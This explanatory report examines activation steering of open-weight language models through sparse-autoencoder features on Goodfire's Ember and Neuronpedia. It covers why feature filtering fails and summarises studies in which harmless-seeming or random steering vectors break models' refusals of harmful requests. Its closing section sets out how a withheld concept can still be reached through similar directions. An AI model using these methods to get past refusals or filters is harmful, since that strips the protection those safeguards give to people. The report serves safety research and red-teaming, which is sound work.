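The experiment shows that features labelled as related to deception were still available after moderation, although deception might seem to fall under "malicious behaviours". But the researchers couldn't use those features to control this particular lie, so removing them might not have protected anyone from it. The researchers call their findings preliminary. Suppressing a behaviour often takes several features at once, so another combination might have worked. Since Llama was already lying, turning the features up was unlikely to make it more deceptive.

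### One feature with two labels

Feature 14179 of Gemma-3-27B, a later open-weight model from Google, shows how a filter could reach opposite decisions about the same feature depending on which label it used. Neuronpedia displays two automated labels for this feature, which was not part of Goodfire's set. The label from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, is "harmful content". The label from GPT-5 is "AI safety/refusal messaging that addresses sexual exploitation or violence", and it includes citing guidelines and offering sources of help as examples.

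Both labels could come from the same passages. When a chatbot refuses a request for sexual violence, its reply also names the harmful subject. One model may have based its label on the subject and the other on the refusal. Neuronpedia's list of tokens the feature promotes doesn't resolve the disagreement, since it includes items such as "istemas", "Gong" and the Spanish word "Porque".

A filter that removes whatever has a harmful-sounding label would treat the feature like this:

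| Label | If amplifying it brings out harmful text | If amplifying it brings out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| "harmful content": the filter removes it | Users lose a harmful control | Users lose a way to make the model more cautious |
| Refusal messaging: the filter keeps it | Users can bring out harmful text | Users can make the model more cautious, or less cautious with a negative strength |

Whether the feature is removed also depends on the filter's design. A filter that searched for words such as "violence" would remove it under either label, because GPT-5's description of the refusals includes what the model is refusing. A filter based on the meaning of the whole label would probably keep the feature under GPT-5's label.

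Even an accurate label might not be enough, as the table's last cell shows, because a refusal feature can be protective or harmful depending on whether the user turns it up or down. Ember kept such a feature, since Goodfire's defence against jailbreaks worked by turning it up. A filter that sorts features by subject can only keep both uses or remove both, unless the host also restricts the strengths users can choose.

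The SAE that Goodfire did filter has similar ambiguities. Neuronpedia added the 70B SAE in autumn 2025, with new automated labels, according to its *fall update*. Neuronpedia labels some of the features remaining after Goodfire's filtering "promoting harmful or violent behavior", "provide harmful output" and "offensive language and content".

The tokens that the features promote leave some doubt about whether these apparent failures are real. For the supposedly offensive feature, they include "ensive", "-language" and "lineman". An offensive lineman is a player in American football, so the feature may have more to do with the word "offensive" than with offensive material. The feature for promoting violence makes "violence", "advocate", "glor" and "cond" more likely. "Cond" could begin either "condone" or "condemn", and a chatbot could use all four tokens in explaining why it won't glorify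 violence.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the three labels long after Goodfire had filtered the SAE, so Goodfire may have seen quite different descriptions. The surviving features are good evidence that another labelling model would have led to different decisions, but much weaker evidence that Goodfire left in features that can steer Llama toward harmful output. The only way to establish that is to amplify the features and read what Llama writes.

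### What the share removed leaves unknown

In a hypothetical example, an SAE has 10,000 live features, 200 of them harmful, and a filter removes 90% of the harmful features (180) and 2% of the harmless ones (196). More than half of the 376 features removed are harmless, and 20 harmful ones remain available.

A worse filter could remove almost the same number of features. If it caught only 60% of the harmful features and wrongly removed 2.6% of the others, it would remove about 375 and leave 80 harmful ones. Dead features can also inflate the share removed. If the SAE had another 4,000 dead features and the better filter removed those too, the share removed would rise to 31% without changing the number of harmful features left.

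| | Features removed | Share of the SAE | Harmful features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better filter | 376 | 3.8% | 20 |
| Worse filter | 375 | 3.8% | 80 |
| Better filter, plus 4,000 dead features | 4,376 | 31% | 20 |

In general, let the SAE have $N$ live features, $H$ of them harmful, and $D$ dead ones. If the filter catches a share $c$ of the harmful features, wrongly removes a share $e$ of the harmless ones and removes all the dead ones, then:

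$$\text{share removed} = \frac{cH + e(N-H) + D}{N + D} \qquad \text{harmful features left} = (1-c)H$$

Goodfire published the share of features removed from each SAE but none of the quantities on the right side of that equation. The 3.5% and 30% could therefore have come from a very good filter or a poor one. The higher share for the 8B model doesn't mean that Goodfire moderated that model more strictly.

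Someone could estimate the missing numbers by amplifying a sample of the surviving features and checking what the model writes for each. A small sample wouldn't be enough. With the better filter, 20 of the 9,624 remaining features are harmful, and a random sample of 100 would have about an 81% chance of containing none of them. A tester would need to check around 1,300 features, each at several strengths, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

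Outsiders can run that kind of test on the SAEs they downloaded, starting with the features whose labels look most suspicious. They can't check which harmless features Goodfire removed by mistake, because that requires the unfiltered SAEs, which Goodfire offered only to safety researchers who asked for them.

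## What does Neuronpedia allow, and what does it restrict?

Outsiders can test the features that Goodfire did not filter out without running Llama themselves. Neuronpedia turned on steering for Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's own SAE on November 22, 2025, according to its newsletter from that month, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. People could therefore keep steering the larger of Ember's two models after Goodfire closed Ember in February 2026. The features that Goodfire had removed from the SAE file were presumably missing on Neuronpedia too, but the site also lets people steer with their own directions.

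### Who runs it, and why

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it was for a while a role-playing game in which visitors wrote explanations of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and began building tools for researchers in general, including tools for steering.

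Decode Research now runs Neuronpedia, and Ashgro is the project's fiscal sponsor. The site lists Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund among its supporters. It has no advertising and no plans to make money.

According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, researchers do the research and Neuronpedia does everything else, such as hosting, charts and sharing. When a group publishes a new set of SAEs or a new method, Neuronpedia puts it online so that other people can try it without setting anything up or owning a GPU, the kind of chip that runs large models.

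### Which models people can steer

In late 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 43 models, from GPT-2 Small to recent releases from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Visitors can steer only some of them, because steering requires "inference", meaning that Neuronpedia keeps the model running on its own computers. For others, Neuronpedia stores only data, such as labels and example passages. The page for Julius Han's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct*, for example, carried a notice that inference was not enabled and that anyone who wanted it should contact the team.

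Neuronpedia lists the models it currently runs on its Available Resources page. Its other pages confirm that users can steer Llama 3.3 70B, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in most of the documentation's examples. In its November 2025 newsletter, Neuronpedia promised steering for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, within days.

Neuronpedia offers some features for Llama 3.1 8B that Goodfire might well have removed. Andy Arditi and a colleague named Chen had looked for "misaligned persona" features, which are linked to a model taking on a character that behaves badly. Neuronpedia put their SAEs for seven layers of the model online, with automated labels, and linked to examples of steering with them. It announced this in a newsletter as research people could try.

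### The steering page

The user first chooses a model and something to steer it with. According to *Steering*, Neuronpedia's guide to the page, the user can pick a preset, search for features by their descriptions, or enter a feature's address. Some presets include a saved demonstration. An address consists of the model, the SAE and the feature's number.

As on Ember, searching by description can miss a badly labelled feature. Neuronpedia's general search can get around this by running text the user enters through the model and listing the features most active on it. The user can then start steering from a feature's page.

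The user can set a slider for each chosen feature to a positive or negative strength. The user then sends a message and receives two replies, the default model's on the left and the steered model's on the right. Clicking "Share" saves the chat and creates a link to it.

Comparing a steered reply with an unsteered one makes the effect of steering easier to judge, but the two can also differ by chance. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and the "temperature" setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so any difference between the replies should come from the steering. Users who prefer some randomness can fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices, to get the same output again.

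A presence penalty makes tokens less likely once the model has written them. This could be misleading at high strengths, because endless repetition is one of the usual signs that someone has pushed a feature too far, and the penalty may hide it. A checkbox controls whether steering also applies to the special markers between turns of a conversation. Goodfire found that many influential features were active on those markers, so leaving the box unchecked may weaken the effect of some of them.

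Programs can do the same things through Neuronpedia's API. One address takes plain text for the model to continue and another takes chat messages, and both return the default and steered outputs. In the guide's example, Gemma 2 2B continues a sentence about the most iconic structure on Earth, with one feature at a strength of 38.5 and a "strength multiple" of 4. The multiple applies to every feature in the request, so the actual strength is 154. These strength values aren't comparable with Ember's.

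### Three ways to apply a strength

The guide offers three steering methods, and the same number on the slider has a different meaning in each. The default is "Simple Additive", the addition described earlier. If the user has chosen several vectors $v_i$ with strengths $\alpha_i$, and the strength multiple is $m$, the activity $x$ becomes:

$$x' = x + m\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The other two methods depend on how much of the vector is already present. Let $u$ be the vector scaled to a length of 1. The amount of activity along the vector, calculated as in the earlier furriness example, is $x \cdot u$. "Orthogonal Decomp" splits the activity into the part along the vector and everything else, leaves everything else alone, and multiplies the part along the vector by the strength:

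$$x' = \big(x - (x \cdot u)\,u\big) + \alpha\,(x \cdot u)\,u$$

The strength multiplies however much of the vector's direction is already in the activity, so a strength of 1 changes nothing and 0 removes the direction completely. If the direction is absent to begin with, no strength can introduce it.

"Projection Cap" treats the strength as a ceiling. It leaves the activity alone if the amount along the vector is below the ceiling, and otherwise reduces that amount to the ceiling:

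$$x' = x - \max(0,\; x \cdot u - \alpha)\,u$$

The invented recipe from earlier shows how much the methods' results can differ. Its "bridges" direction already has a length of 1, and the activity along it is 0.46 on "flour" and 4.5 on "Brooklyn". The SAE's value for "Brooklyn" was 4 because its encoder subtracted 0.5, but these methods don't use the encoder. The table gives the amount of "bridges" in the activity after steering with each method.

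| Method and strength | "flour" | "Brooklyn" |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| Simple Additive, 2 | 2.46 | 6.5 |
| Orthogonal Decomp, 2 | 0.92 | 9 |
| Projection Cap, 2 | 0.46 | 2 |
| Simple Additive, −2 | −1.54 | 2.5 |
| Orthogonal Decomp, −2 | −0.92 | −9 |
| Projection Cap, −2 | −2 | −2 |

Addition is the natural choice for bringing a concept into an unrelated conversation, since it has the same effect on every word. Orthogonal decomposition exaggerates a concept mainly where it already appears, so it barely changes the strength of the bridge concept at "flour" but doubles it at "Brooklyn". The cap at 2 has no effect at "flour" and cuts the concept's strength at "Brooklyn" by more than half.

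The same strength can have different effects under different methods, so a user who changes the method may need to reset the slider. For one of Neuronpedia's example vectors, 44 is a reasonable strength under addition. Under orthogonal decomposition, it would multiply the activation's existing component along the vector by 44, and as a ceiling it might be too high to have any effect. The guide's general rule that a negative strength removes a feature also fits addition best. Under orthogonal decomposition, a strength of 0 removes the feature, while −2 reverses the component and doubles its size.

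Reversing the vector turns the cap into a floor, because an upper limit on activity in one direction is a lower limit in the opposite direction. Anthropic uses such a limit, which it calls activation capping, to keep a model from drifting out of its usual assistant character.

### Vectors from outside the menu

None of the three formulas requires the direction to come from an SAE. Neuronpedia lets signed-in users upload any vector for a supported model. The guide suggests making one from contrastive pairs, by averaging differences in activity as described earlier, or from a probe, a simple detector trained to recognise a concept in a model's activity.

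To upload a vector, the user supplies a list of numbers, a name, a default strength, and the model, layer and exact point within the layer where the vector applies. Neuronpedia then creates a page for the vector like the ones for SAE features and adds it to the user's presets. A short program from Neuronpedia uploads a vector called "dinosaurs" for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with a default strength of 44 at layer 20. When the program prompts the steered model for a one-sentence story, the model outputs: "The last dinosaur roared, its breath a smoke-filled mirror of the dying sun."

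Some of Neuronpedia's other tools also include steering. The Jacobian Lens, for example, shows concepts that a model "holds in mind" at each token, and users can steer those concepts or swap one for another.

Someone who can make a vector for a concept can upload it and steer with it even if Neuronpedia has no feature for that concept, though this is less convenient. Screening uploaded vectors by name wouldn't do much to restrict concepts, because the uploader picks the name. People who can't make their own vectors still depend on the features and vectors that others have provided.

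Adding a whole SAE to the public site is harder than uploading one vector, because whoever trained the SAE and generated pages for its features has to contact Neuronpedia to get them into the shared database. The team therefore has some say over which SAEs appear, although it doesn't mention screening them for potentially harmful features.

### Limits on use

Uploading a vector requires a free account and a key that identifies the account. Steering with an existing feature may require neither, since the guide's example request for it contains no key. Each user can make up to 240 steering requests an hour.

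That is enough for a fairly thorough test. Under the assumptions of the earlier hypothetical example, checking about 1,300 of Goodfire's surviving features would give a good chance of finding a harmful one. Testing each feature at five strengths with one prompt would take 6,500 requests, or just over 27 hours.

The cap seems meant to protect Neuronpedia's hardware. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) announced new software for running the models, which handled over 40 times as much work as a standard alternative on one large model. Lin wrote that the extra speed would let Neuronpedia raise its rate limits, host larger models and allow longer outputs. Faster software would not be a reason to relax limits meant to prevent misuse.

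Neuronpedia's rules on conduct are short and informal. Its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids anything illegal in California or the user's jurisdiction, such as spamming the site or abusing its voting system, but adds that "We're not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". The other main rule is "Don't be mean". Neuronpedia will ban people who are abusive or harmful to other users, and it reserves the right to define harmful behaviour.

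Neither the guide nor the terms prohibits steering towards any specific feature, concept or kind of output. Someone who made a model write threats in a private chat might not break either rule if they broke no law and didn't send the threats to anyone. The terms date from January 2025, ten months before Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, which it called its biggest model yet. It may have been easier then to doubt that a steered model could help anyone do something illegal.

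Neuronpedia saves steering results so that it can show them again without using its GPUs. Other people can't browse these results unless the user shares a link. In principle, the team could use these records to look into a complaint, but the policy's stated reason for keeping them is to save time and computing power, and it doesn't mention monitoring.

Goodfire screened Ember's features and the text going into and out of it. Neuronpedia may screen neither. Its developer instructions, as reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, divide the system into four services: the website, the database, a server that runs and steers models, and a service that writes labels. None of these is for moderation. The interface in Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* package has 12 functions, including two for steering, and none of their names refers to screening features, prompts or outputs.

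This is fairly good evidence that Neuronpedia has no separate moderation system, but it doesn't rule out screening. A few lines in the website's code could block certain words, or a person could hide a feature by hand, and neither would necessarily appear in a list of services or function names. Any training the models had to refuse harmful requests also still applies, except where steering interferes with it.

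### The case for openness

Lin argues for open tools because AI safety needs faster research. He writes that nobody yet understands how language models work inside, and that new models appear often. He thinks it would be a mistake to assume that advanced AI will naturally be well-disposed towards people. If better tools raised the probability of a good outcome by even 0.01%, he thinks they would save many lives in expectation.

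As an example of a direct safety use, Lin described a red-teaming prototype that Neuronpedia built by making a few changes to the steering page. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a model misbehave. Lin added that the team could easily have extended the prototype to topics such as deception and violence.

Red-teaming a model for violence requires features for violence, which are among those a filter would remove. Goodfire let safety researchers request the features it had withheld. Neuronpedia doesn't require students or hobbyists to prove that they are safety researchers. The prototype shows that the same controls can help people trying to make models safer. But Lin reported no discoveries from it, so it doesn't show how much open access to the controls has improved safety.

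Neuronpedia has continued to invite this kind of testing. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) introduced a demonstration of activation capping on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and encouraged readers to try to break it with their own chats and share the results. The demonstration included a prepared example that referred to self-harm, with a warning attached.

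Lin published Neuronpedia's code on 31 March 2025, along with more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models and over 60 million features. He said he did so because every collaboration with researchers had depended on his small team's time, and open code would let researchers build the parts they needed themselves. The MIT licence lets people use and change the code with very few conditions.

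Anyone can now run a private copy of Neuronpedia, including steering, with their own models and SAEs. A new copy's database is empty until its owner imports data, and the instructions support running only one model at a time on a local machine. But the owner decides how many requests to allow and what to screen, if anything. If Neuronpedia barred features on its own site, people with copies could ignore the change.

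### How it differs from Ember

Goodfire hoped that Ember would lead to "new research and new products", and put a lot of work into tools such as AutoSteer and conditional steering, which help developers get usable results. Neuronpedia's steering guide describes no similar tools, so users have to adjust the sliders until the output looks right. But they can choose from a wider range of models, compare the output with a default reply, and supply their own vectors.

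The hourly limit also makes Neuronpedia's public site poorly suited to running a product. If 100 people used a chatbot that relied on it and each sent three messages an hour, the developer would need 300 requests an hour but could make only 240. Ember was built for developers to use in products for their own customers, whereas someone who steers a model on Neuronpedia's website usually reads the answers themselves, alongside the model's unsteered answers.

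## Do the features that pass the filter leave refusals intact?

Features that pass the filter often don't leave refusals intact, at least in the one SAE that researchers have tested this way. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 features from the SAE that Goodfire had published for Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire had filtered the SAE before publishing it, so all 1,000 had passed. The researchers amplified the features one at a time and asked the model for harmful things that it normally refuses. For most of the features, the model answered at least one of the requests.

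A filter like Goodfire's is meant to remove features for harmful concepts, such as a feature for threats that makes the model write threats. Korznikov and colleagues wanted to know whether turning up any concept, even one like branding, makes a model more willing to help with unrelated harmful requests.

### A thousand features and a hundred requests

The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware, harassment and disinformation. Without steering, Llama refused all of them, so its harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful requests a model answers instead of refusing) was 0%.

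The researchers steered by addition at layer 19, on every token of the request and the reply except the special markers. They set the strength relative to the model's ordinary activity:

$$x' = x + c\,\mu\,v$$

Here $v$ is the feature's direction scaled to a length of 1, and $\mu$ is the average length of the model's activity at that layer. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the main test, $c$ was 0.75, so the push was three-quarters of the activity's average length.

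In the invented recipe from earlier, the activity has a length of about 3.0 on "flour" and 4.6 on "Brooklyn", which averages 3.8. A $c$ of 0.75 would therefore add about 2.9 × bridges. This is a strong push: on "flour", the amount of "bridges" would rise from 0.46 to about 3.3, slightly more than the 3 of "cooking". A $c$ of 0.75 has no fixed relation to a setting of 0.75 on Ember.

The model always generated the most likely next token, so each of the 100,000 pairs of feature and request had a single reply. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each reply was harmful. It was instructed to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe, even if the text mentioned harmful facts.

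The model complied with harmful requests in about 4,600 of the 100,000 replies, an average rate of 4.6%. When amplified, 817 of the 1,000 features led the model to answer at least one request it otherwise refused, and 353 led it to answer at least five. No feature did so for more than 35 requests.

The features clearly differed in how much they weakened refusals. 183 features broke no refusals, while at least seven broke 25 or more. If every pair had had the same 4.6% chance of a broken refusal, about 991 features would have broken at least one, and almost none would have broken more than 15. A host that could identify the worst features in advance would have good reason to remove them.

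### What the labels leave out

A feature's label is little help in predicting whether amplifying it will weaken refusals. Korznikov and colleagues found that the features that weakened refusals most included ones labeled "brand identity", "physical positioning" and "technical implementations". Anyone checking the labels for danger would let all three through, and a developer might well amplify "brand identity" to give a company's chatbot a consistent style.

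More accurate labels wouldn't solve this. The "brand identity" label could correctly describe both what activates the feature and what the model writes when the feature is amplified, without mentioning the loss of refusals, which would show up only when someone asked for something harmful. Even the descriptions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote from a model's output would probably omit it, because they cover the words a feature promotes, not the requests the model stops refusing.

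The researchers also tried the "brand identity" feature on Goodfire's live API, again with Llama 3.1 8B, using the default steering settings. The model complied with all five harmful requests they show. Its replies opened with notes or disclaimers, or presented the material as hypothetical or fictional, but still provided what the user had asked for.

This was a useful check because the researchers left the steering strength to Goodfire, whereas they had chosen it themselves in their main experiment. The result also suggests that Goodfire's screening of Ember's inputs and outputs either let these exchanges through or didn't apply to them. But the researchers picked this feature because it had already broken many refusals, and they present the five replies as examples without saying how many requests they tried. The case study therefore shows that the problem could occur on the public service,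 but not how often it did.

Nobody can repeat the case study now that Goodfire has closed the API. The API's default settings were proprietary, so a reconstruction could only approximate them. Researchers can still redo the main experiment with the downloaded SAE.

### Why a short safety test misses most of them

If labels don't identify the risky features, a host could amplify each feature, send the model a few harmful requests and remove the feature if the model complies. This test works only if features that make the model comply with one harmful request tend to make it comply with others too.

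Korznikov and colleagues took the three most vulnerable and the three least vulnerable categories of request, and calculated how likely a feature that broke a refusal in one category was to break a randomly chosen refusal in another. The probability was usually only slightly higher than for features in general. Features also transferred poorly between requests within the same category. The only pattern they found was that features that broke refusals in the least vulnerable categories were slightly more likely to break them in the most vulnerable ones. So a feature that leaves refusals intact in a test on fraud could still break them on malware, or on another request about fraud.

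The table gives the chance that a feature passes a short test without breaking any refusals, assuming the host picks its test requests at random from the same 100.

| Refusals the feature breaks, out of 100 | Passes a test of 5 requests | Passes a test of 10 | Passes a test of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 55% |
| 5 | 77% | 58% | 5% |
| 35 | 11% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Testing a feature on five requests would usually catch one as bad as the worst in the study. But about three times out of four, it would miss a feature that breaks five refusals, and more than a third of the features broke at least that many. The host would need 45 requests to catch such a feature 95% of the time.

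The researchers call comprehensive screening "practically infeasible", which seems too strong for a fixed list of requests. If about 45,000 features remain in the SAE, testing each on all 100 requests at one strength would take 4.5 million replies, roughly 45 times as many as the researchers generated. A company could afford that. The harder problem is that users can ask for things not on the list, choose other strengths, and amplify several features at once.

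The host would then have to decide how many broken refusals to allow per feature. If it removed every feature that broke even one of the 100 refusals, it would lose 817 of the 1,000 features in this sample, leaving users with very few to steer with. If it allowed up to four, it could keep 647, but many of those would still break one or two refusals.

### How far to trust the numbers

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, reported an average harmful compliance rate of 11% for Goodfire's features, with 668 of them breaking at least five refusals and the most potent breaking 49. The February 2026 revision lowered these figures to 4.6%, 353 and 35, although one figure caption still has 668, apparently left over from the first version. The first version used a $c$ of 2.0 and the revision used 0.75, which may account for most of the drop. If so, the damage depends heavily on how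 strongly the user steers the model.

The claim about random directions has also changed. The researchers steered with random directions, which stood for no concept, as well as with features. According to the original abstract, random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model, and SAE features added another two to four percentage points. The abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 1–13% for random directions and describes the potential for harm from SAE features only as "comparable".

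The newer wording fits the evidence better, because the extra two to four points came from a test with a single request. On the full set of 100 requests, random directions in Llama 3.1 8B produced an average rate of 4.6%, the same as Goodfire's features, and 387 of the 1,000 directions broke at least five refusals. The comparison is inexact because the random directions were added at the middle of the model and the features at layer 19. In a closely related Llama model, random steering did the most damage around the middle layers, so random directions might have done less at layer 19.

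If random directions do as much damage as features, amplifying a feature isn't especially dangerous compared with any other push of the same size. That would make the original paper's findings somewhat less alarming, but it would also make filtering less useful. A random direction has no label or concept for a filter to block, so removing more concepts from the menu wouldn't restore the refusals if almost any sufficiently hard push can break some of them.

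The researchers also couldn't determine whether Goodfire's filter helped, because they had no access to the removed features. Steering with those features might have prevented far more refusals, or made the model produce harmful material without being asked.

For each of the 100 requests, the researchers took one reply that the judge had marked as harmful and compared the verdict with human annotations. The judge was wrong about six, a precision of 94%. Applying that precision to the whole set would lower the average from 4.6% to about 4.3%. The count of 817 is less reliable, since one mistaken verdict is enough to put a feature on the list. The researchers didn't measure how many harmful replies the judge had missed, so the true average could also be higher.

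Korznikov and colleagues used a judge that checked whether each reply was harmful and counted gibberish as safe. This matters because a badly disrupted model may stop refusing only because it has stopped making sense, and a study that counted only refusals would then overstate the harm. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature, in other models and SAEs, brought refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe requests, which it attributes to general disruption.

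The largest remaining gap is that the tested features all came from one SAE, at one layer of one fairly small model. No comparable result exists for the features of Llama 3.3 70B, Ember's larger model.

### Do these features just switch off refusal?

A simple explanation would be that the features happen to overlap with the direction that controls refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from a model's activity stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. If the "brand identity" feature pointed partly the opposite way, amplifying it would make the model less likely to refuse. A host could then screen features by calculating their overlap with the refusal direction, without running any requests.

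Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 features that broke the most refusals with the refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity was 0.027. Each list of activity in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.016 above or below zero. The features were therefore about as unrelated to the refusal direction as random directions would be.

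The feature that broke 35 refusals had a similarity of 0.0052. At a $c$ of 0.75, amplifying it would have moved the model's activity along the refusal direction by about 0.4% of the activity's usual length. The shift is about 1.7% for a feature that broke 29 refusals and had a similarity of −0.022. Shifts this small seem unlikely to have switched off refusal by themselves. The researchers suggest that amplifying a feature interferes with the model's later processing in some more complicated way, but they didn't trace how.

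Other vectors do overlap with refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues used contrasting pairs of answers, without an SAE, to make vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and hostility to gay rights. They tested the vectors on JailbreakBench in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: four from Alibaba's Qwen family, a Llama 2 and a Gemma.

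When the researchers made harmful requests plainly, steering usually changed the harmful compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. When they combined steering with simple jailbreak prompts, the rate rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. Within the Qwen family, larger models changed more than smaller ones, so Llama 3.3 70B may not be safer than the 8B model.

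In this study, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it raised harmful compliance. On plain requests, the correlation ranged from −0.78 to −0.96 across all six models. Under one type of jailbreak prompt, it was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models, but there was almost none in the smallest. The pattern is consistent, although each correlation rests on only nine vectors.

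A vector's subject was a much poorer guide to its effect on refusals. Steering towards openness generally made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, while steering towards hostility to gay rights made them less likely to. A moderator going by the names would surely keep the openness vector and remove the hostility one. There are good reasons to remove it, but doing so wouldn't help protect refusals.

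Overlap with the refusal direction explains only part of the change in harmful compliance. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from their vectors, the average change shrank by 11–25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may depend on more than one direction, or that later layers may recreate the removed part.

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, tested Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the Goodfire experiment. They steered it towards corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested it with plain harmful requests and several kinds of jailbreak. Steering raised the average harmful compliance rate from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the worst case from 4.7% to 51.2%. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors lowered the average only to 10.8%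 and didn't change the worst case. A correction the researchers trained to fix the problem lowered the average to 2.3%, so most of the increase in the average can be avoided.

Steering can probably weaken a model's safeguards in at least two ways, which would reconcile these results. A sycophancy vector comes from answers in which the model does or doesn't go along with the user. Refusing is one way of not going along, so some overlap with the refusal direction is to be expected. A branding feature and a random direction have no such connection to refusal, yet both can break refusals. Checking for overlap with the refusal direction would therefore catch only the first kind of failure.

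### Harmless aims with the same result

Developers may weaken a model's refusals without trying to. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied developers who steer a model to make it more useful and then offer it to the public. The researchers built two steering vectors entirely from harmless data. One made the model more compliant, so that it would refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other made it answer in JSON.

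Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. The researchers then gave three models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. Both vectors raised harmful compliance in all three models, even without a jailbreak attempt. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B.

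The result for the compliance vector isn't very surprising, because the researchers made it by reversing a vector for refusal. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found much the same when steering models to stop refusing harmless requests. Resistance to jailbreaks fell in every model tested, by 35–55% in an 8B Llama and by 8–16% in a 3B one. The JSON result is more troubling, because a request for tidy formatting has no obvious connection with safety and no filter for harmful concepts would flag it.

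Steering also made deliberate jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack worked on 77% of the requests to Llama 2 7B without steering, 95% with the compliance vector, and about 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but they were tested on only 50 requests, so an increase from 10% to 14% with the JSON vector means two more successes.

Xiong and colleagues think the damage happens mainly at the start of the reply. The chance that a model writes a reply $y$ to a request $x$ splits into two parts:

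$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k})$$

The probability of a reply is the chance of its opening $k$ tokens multiplied by the chance of the rest given that opening. Safety training seems to work largely on the opening. A reply that starts with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that starts with "Sure" or the opening bracket of a JSON answer tends to be helpful. Steering would therefore need to disturb only the first few words to get past the refusal.

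Their measurements support this. They compared the steered and unsteered models' token-by-token predictions on 125 harmful replies written by another model. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens, and the difference then shrank quickly. They also found that steering moved harmful requests closer to harmless ones in the model's activity, so that about 60% of them fell on the harmless side of a dividing line. However, that line came from a two-dimensional map of the activity, and such maps can distort distances badly.

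The same account might explain the "brand identity" feature. On Goodfire's API, the replies opened with notes and disclaimers, followed by the harmful material, where Llama would normally have refused outright. This is only a guess, because nobody has made the token-by-token comparison for Goodfire's features.

In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the attackers could only send messages to a model that its developer had already steered, and they couldn't see or control the steering. A developer who saved an Ember variant with a friendly brand voice could likewise have weakened refusals for every customer who used the chatbot. Testing the brand voice on ordinary questions would have given little warning of this. When Li and colleagues checked three of their vectors on two tests of general knowledge, the scores of the two largest models changed by no more than 3.2 points.

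## Can a withheld concept be reached another way?

A withheld concept can still be reached another way in an open-weight model. An SAE is a list of directions that someone has found in a model, and removing a feature from that list doesn't change the model, which still represents the concept and uses it whenever it processes or generates text about the subject.

In the invented recipe from earlier, the activity on "Brooklyn" is (1, 2.7, 3.6), which the SAE approximates as 1 × cooking plus 4 × bridges, with an error of (0, 0.3, 0.4). If the host deletes the bridge feature, the SAE's copy shrinks to (1, 0, 0) and the error grows to (0, 2.7, 3.6). The tool adds the error back after steering, so the later layers still receive (1, 2.7, 3.6). The user loses only the slider for bridges, and the amount of bridge in the activity stays the same.

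Researchers have trouble removing knowledge from a model even when they change its parameters. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget something. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Deleting a feature from an SAE is a much weaker step because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

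### What the remaining features can do

A user who can't find the withheld feature may still find one that points in a similar direction. Let $u$ be the withheld direction and $v$ a feature that is still available, both scaled to a length of 1, and let $\rho$ be their cosine similarity. Steering with $v$ at strength $\alpha$ then adds:

$$\alpha v = \alpha\rho\,u + \alpha\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;w$$

Here $w$ is a direction perpendicular to $u$. The $u$ term pushes toward the withheld concept, and the $w$ term is a side effect. The table uses invented similarities to compare three features that could each supply a push of 4 toward the withheld concept.

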